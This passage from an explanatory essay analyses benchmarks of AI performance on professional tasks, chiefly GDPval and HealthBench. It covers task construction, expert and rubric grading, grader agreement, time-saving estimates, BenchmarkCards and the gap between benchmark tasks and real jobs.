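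Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that this is the wrong way to choose. They expect AI revenue to come mainly from a few fields, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and built a benchmark around those fields. The best model scores 12% on it. Choosing those fields makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but it leaves out government, real estate and insurance, so employers in those industries will learn more from GDPval.

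OpenAI recruited people with at least 4 years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average, to write the tasks. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and about one in ten got in. Each writer then completed a practice task and revised it until a reviewer approved it.

A GDPval task consists of a request, often reference files, and the expert's finished work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* includes one of the requests in full. In it, the audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan that each venue can use to set up. The request specifies who sings, who listens through earphones and where the drummer's loudspeaker goes. The front of the stage must be at the bottom of the page, and the loudspeakers must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

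At least three people reviewed each task, and the average was five. One of them, from the same occupation, checked that a colleague could complete the task with the material supplied. This check makes the test fair, but it also removes tasks that a professional couldn't do without calling the client first.

Contributors were not allowed to include personal or confidential information. When reviewers found some, the contributor replaced it with realistic fictional data. GDPval tasks come from actual work, but an expert rewrote the request and chose the files, so the tasks fall somewhere between real cases and vignettes.

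The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and kept the other 1,100 private.

### How experts graded the work

To grade the stage plan, another audio technician would see the request and two unlabeled plans, one by a model and one by the expert, and pick the better one or call it a tie. OpenAI had each model do each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded every attempt.

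The comparison was not perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but kept each model's style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. Graders would often agree by chance. If a model won half its comparisons and the graders flipped coins, they would agree 50% of the time. Chance agreement is higher for a weak model. GPT-4o, for example, beat the expert about one time in eight. Two graders who each picked its work at random one time in eight would agree 78% of the time, ignoring ties, because 0.125² + 0.875² ≈ 0.78. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, so the 71% average probably overstates agreement about the strong ones.

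OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. But the grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The GPT-5.5 grader in the study of Chinese judgments had a similar problem. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for grading.

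### From 48% to 85%

In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. The first version of the paper called this "just over half", which a later version corrected to "just under half". Claude did especially well on layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions.

By April 2026, the best score had risen to 84.9%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists these results:

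| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

If these scores come from the 220 public tasks, their standard errors range from about 2.4 points for GPT-5.5 to 3.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore clearly behind, but the order of the other three could be due to chance. OpenAI does not seem to have published a score for its GPT-6 models.

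Counting ties as successes also raises every score. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time and split the rest evenly, each would score 55%. At that tie rate, a model that scored just above 50% could still be slightly worse than the experts.

Artificial Analysis keeps a more current ranking based on the public tasks, but it compares models only with one another. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins:

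chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. By this formula, Claude would win about 51% of comparisons with Muse Wonder Full and 82% with the DeepSeek model that Artificial Analysis fixes at 1600. The comparisons include no human work, so the ranking can't show whether any of these models does better than a professional.

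### What happens when the expert has to check

A model can beat the expert's work most of the time and still save little time, because someone has to check the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports OpenAI's estimate that models complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts. That figure leaves out checking. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once and does the work by hand when the result isn't good enough:

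time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, w is the share of results that the expert accepts, and H is the time to do the task by hand. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons, so w was 0.39. The total time with GPT-5 is about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. With GPT-4o, the expert would take longer than by hand.

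If experts accepted 85% of a model's results, they would work about 2.3 times as fast. Even if they accepted everything, the speedup could not exceed about 3.6, because the review would still take 109 minutes. The formula underestimates the speedup in that an expert can often repair a flawed document without starting over. It also ignores the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. When other experts looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost to the human, they rated about 3% of its results as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They considered most of the rest usable, and in 23% of their ratings they preferred GPT-5's version to the human's.

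### Shorter prompts

The prompts in GDPval give much more guidance than many managers do. To test how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They cut details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and had trouble working out the context.

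The GDPval paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart, for an earlier version of the task set, so we can't compare it with the main scores. The paper also doesn't mention giving human experts the short prompts. If the experts worked from the full request, or had done the original job themselves, they knew more about the task than GPT-5 did.

A model can find some of the missing details, such as a figure, by searching the files, and a good analyst would be expected to do this. But it can't work out from a short request that the band's manager wants the loudspeakers numbered counterclockwise. A technician would ask or look at last year's plan, and GDPval allows neither. The experiment would be more informative if it removed these two kinds of detail separately and let the model ask about the second.

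### HealthBench

HealthBench grades answers with rubrics instead of comparing them with an expert's work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. The model writes the next reply in each conversation, and an automatic grader checks it against a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation. As in LiveMedBench, each rubric point adds to or subtracts from the score, and physicians give more important points more weight.

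The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals and global health. One theme consists of requests that leave out an important fact. A good reply asks for that fact or explains how the advice depends on it.

In an invented example, a man writes that he has a terrible pain in his side and asks what to take for it. Two replies both ask how long he has had the pain. Reply A also suggests a kidney stone as the cause and recommends ibuprofen. Reply B names no condition, but it asks whether he has a fever and tells him to go to an emergency department if he does.

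| Rubric point | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about fever and explains that it would be an emergency | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Mentions a kidney stone as a possible cause | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Recommends a painkiller without asking about kidney disease | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | 25 available | 9 | 20 |

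The score is the total divided by the points available for good content, so A gets 9/25, or 36%, and B gets 20/25, or 80%. A would have done better than B on an exam question that asked for the diagnosis.

The result depends on the weights. If the physicians had given 3 points for the fever and 10 for the kidney stone, A would get 14 out of 23 (61%) and B would get 13 (57%). Most doctors would probably consider those weights wrong, because a fever with a blocked ureter is dangerous. But in less obvious cases, two careful physicians could choose different weights and so rank the same models differently.

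HealthBench grades only one reply. Reply B gets credit for asking about the fever, but the man never answers, so the test can't show whether the model would use the answer well. The simulated consultations in the dental study measure this better.

### The professional edition

In April 2026, OpenAI released a version of HealthBench based on the requests clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Physicians wrote conversations for three kinds of work: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). At least three physicians then wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds.

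The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI announced this result together with the product it was promoting. The researchers chose examples partly because OpenAI's models did badly on them, so, as with ClinEdge, the scores are not everyday error rates. However, this selection should favor the doctors, so it can't explain why GPT-5.4 won.

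The rubrics could help explain it, since they tend to favor long replies. A blind comparison like GDPval's would be a useful check because clinicians could choose a shorter answer if they preferred it.

### The same systems on three tests

In a comparison published in Nature Medicine in 2026, general models beat specialized medical tools on MedQA, HealthBench and real clinicians' questions. A hospital that had only the MedQA scores would have picked the type of system that also did better on the clinicians' questions.

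MedQA was less useful for choosing among the general models. Gemini scored highest on MedQA with 97.4%, but GPT scored highest on HealthBench with 88.0%. The strongest models in the study of Chinese judgments showed a similar pattern.

The change of leader could have several causes. At 97.4%, a model misses 26 questions in 1,000, so a few questions can decide first place on MedQA. HealthBench also gives points for communication and asking for context, which MedQA doesn't measure. And because OpenAI created HealthBench, its standard for a good reply may be closer to the one OpenAI uses to train its models. The 9-point difference between the two scores means little, because MedQA scores are a share of questions and HealthBench scores are a share of rubric points.

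For a hospital, the clinicians' questions are probably the most relevant of the three tests, because they are closest to what its staff would type.

### A card for a licensing exam

A buyer who sees only "97.4% on MedQA" can't easily tell what the test left out. In May 2026, Raman and colleagues proposed that the makers of health benchmarks publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form listing the test's assumptions. Anyone who wants to use a model would then add a column saying whether each assumption holds in their own setting.

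The card below covers a licensing exam and a hospital that wants help with diagnosis and choosing medical tests. It follows one that Raman and colleagues filled in, except for the first row. They listed the exam's intended use as guidance on which medical tests to run, but licensing boards write these exams to decide whether a person may practice.

| Question | Licensing exam | Does this hold in the hospital? |
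|---|---|---|
| What is the test for? | Checking whether a future doctor knows enough to practice | No, the hospital wants help with patients |
| Who wrote the questions? | Clinicians and teachers | Partly, because they know medicine but staff ask different questions |
| Does each question include all the facts needed? | Yes | No, facts arrive over time and someone has to ask for them |
| Is there one exchange or several? | One | No, doctors go back and forth with the model |
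| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, a doctor decides |
| What does the score measure? | Correct answers | No, the hospital cares about correct diagnoses and sensible tests |

A better benchmark could fix the mismatches in the second, third and fourth rows, but not those in the last two, which depend on what happens after the model answers.

Raman and colleagues recommend testing the assumptions in stages, starting with those that are least expensive to test. A hospital could collect a small sample of its doctors' real questions and see how much worse the model does on them than on the benchmark. It would fix any large problems this revealed before running a trial in which doctors make the decisions.

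Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that practitioners already know all this. They argue that people may know a patient's question differs from a doctor's, but not how much that matters. In their analysis of the Oxford trial, replacing the doctors' full descriptions with users' own messages lowered the models' scores by 12 percentage points, and moving to a real conversation lowered them by another 19. These figures depend on the order of the changes, and another trial could give quite different ones. Still, they give developers good reason to work on the conversation first.

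Nobody has tested whether the cards change anyone's decisions. The published examples also don't cover contamination or grading errors, so a card could look fine for a test with many faulty questions. Software benchmarks could use a card too. Raman and colleagues make an exception for coding, where they consider tests representative of real use, but METR's review of code that passed SWE-bench suggests otherwise, since maintainers would have rejected much of it.

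### What builders have to give up

A card for GDPval would list several of the same limits. Each request supplies the facts, the model gets one attempt, and the score measures whether an expert prefers the result. An expert's preference can be a poor guide to outcomes. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers preferred notes written with a model's help, but the model did not make the workers better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

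Some of these limits come from choices that anyone building a realistic test has to make. A public test lets outsiders find errors, as they did with SWE-bench, but it also lets developers train on the tasks. Its builders must also remove private details, which may include the unusual facts that made the original case difficult. A private test avoids much of this, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs it.

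GDPval publishes some tasks and keeps the rest private, but the original results came only from the public ones. Memorization should help less than it does on SWE-bench, because a stage plan has no single correct answer. Developers could still practice on similar requests. Publishing each model's private and public scores side by side would show whether this practice had helped.

Artificial Analysis also runs a fully private test of long business projects, called AA-Briefcase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads that test with 1811, compared with 1796 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus is ahead of Sonnet on the public GDPval tasks. The margins of error overlap on both tests, so the change in order is not evidence that Opus benefited from exposure to the public tasks.

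Expert grading is expensive. With three attempts at each of 220 tasks and three graders per attempt, one model needs 1,980 comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes on average the first time an expert graded a task. At the median wages they use, that comes to about $90,000 to $170,000 per model if experts grade each comparison separately. OpenAI can afford this for a few models a year, but a hospital or a university group usually can't. Rubrics cost less per model because experts write them once and an automatic grader applies them to every model, but the grader only gives credit for what those experts thought to include.

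The tasks most like real work are also the hardest to grade. A multiple-choice answer is easy to check, but two good lawyers can write quite different memos, and a test that accepts only one version will fail the other, as the pylint test did with function names. GDPval accepts any version that an expert likes, but its graders often disagree. HealthBench is in between because it grades free-form answers against fixed rubric points.

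### A tidy task is not a job

The GDPval paper acknowledges that the test doesn't measure whole jobs. The test leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, private data, a company's own software or talking to other people. Its public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 activities in the government list it uses, or about 14%. A model that beat the experts on all of these tasks might still be unable to replace a lawyer or a nurse, who spends much of the day on work that GDPval omits.

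The tasks may be less artificial than critics assume. Practitioners rated 89% of the public prompts as about as clear as real instructions, and fewer than 3% as too detailed. However, those prompts had already passed a review for whether a colleague could complete them, so their clarity isn't surprising. The ratings also don't show how many real assignments would have failed that review.

Newer tests try to include some of the complications of real work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives models tax work in 50 simulated settings with 1,789 files in total, where records conflict and clients don't know which problems to raise. Surge sells data and tests to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models still need both.

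One of its cases concerns Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it did not mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, because the seller must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. If the sale fell through and she waited for a better offer, she could lose the tax break.

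The agent's reply to Anna's question would be correct according to an answer key, even though it leaves out the deadline. A grader using a rubric would catch the omission only if the tax professional who wrote the rubric had thought to include the deadline, which the client never asked about.
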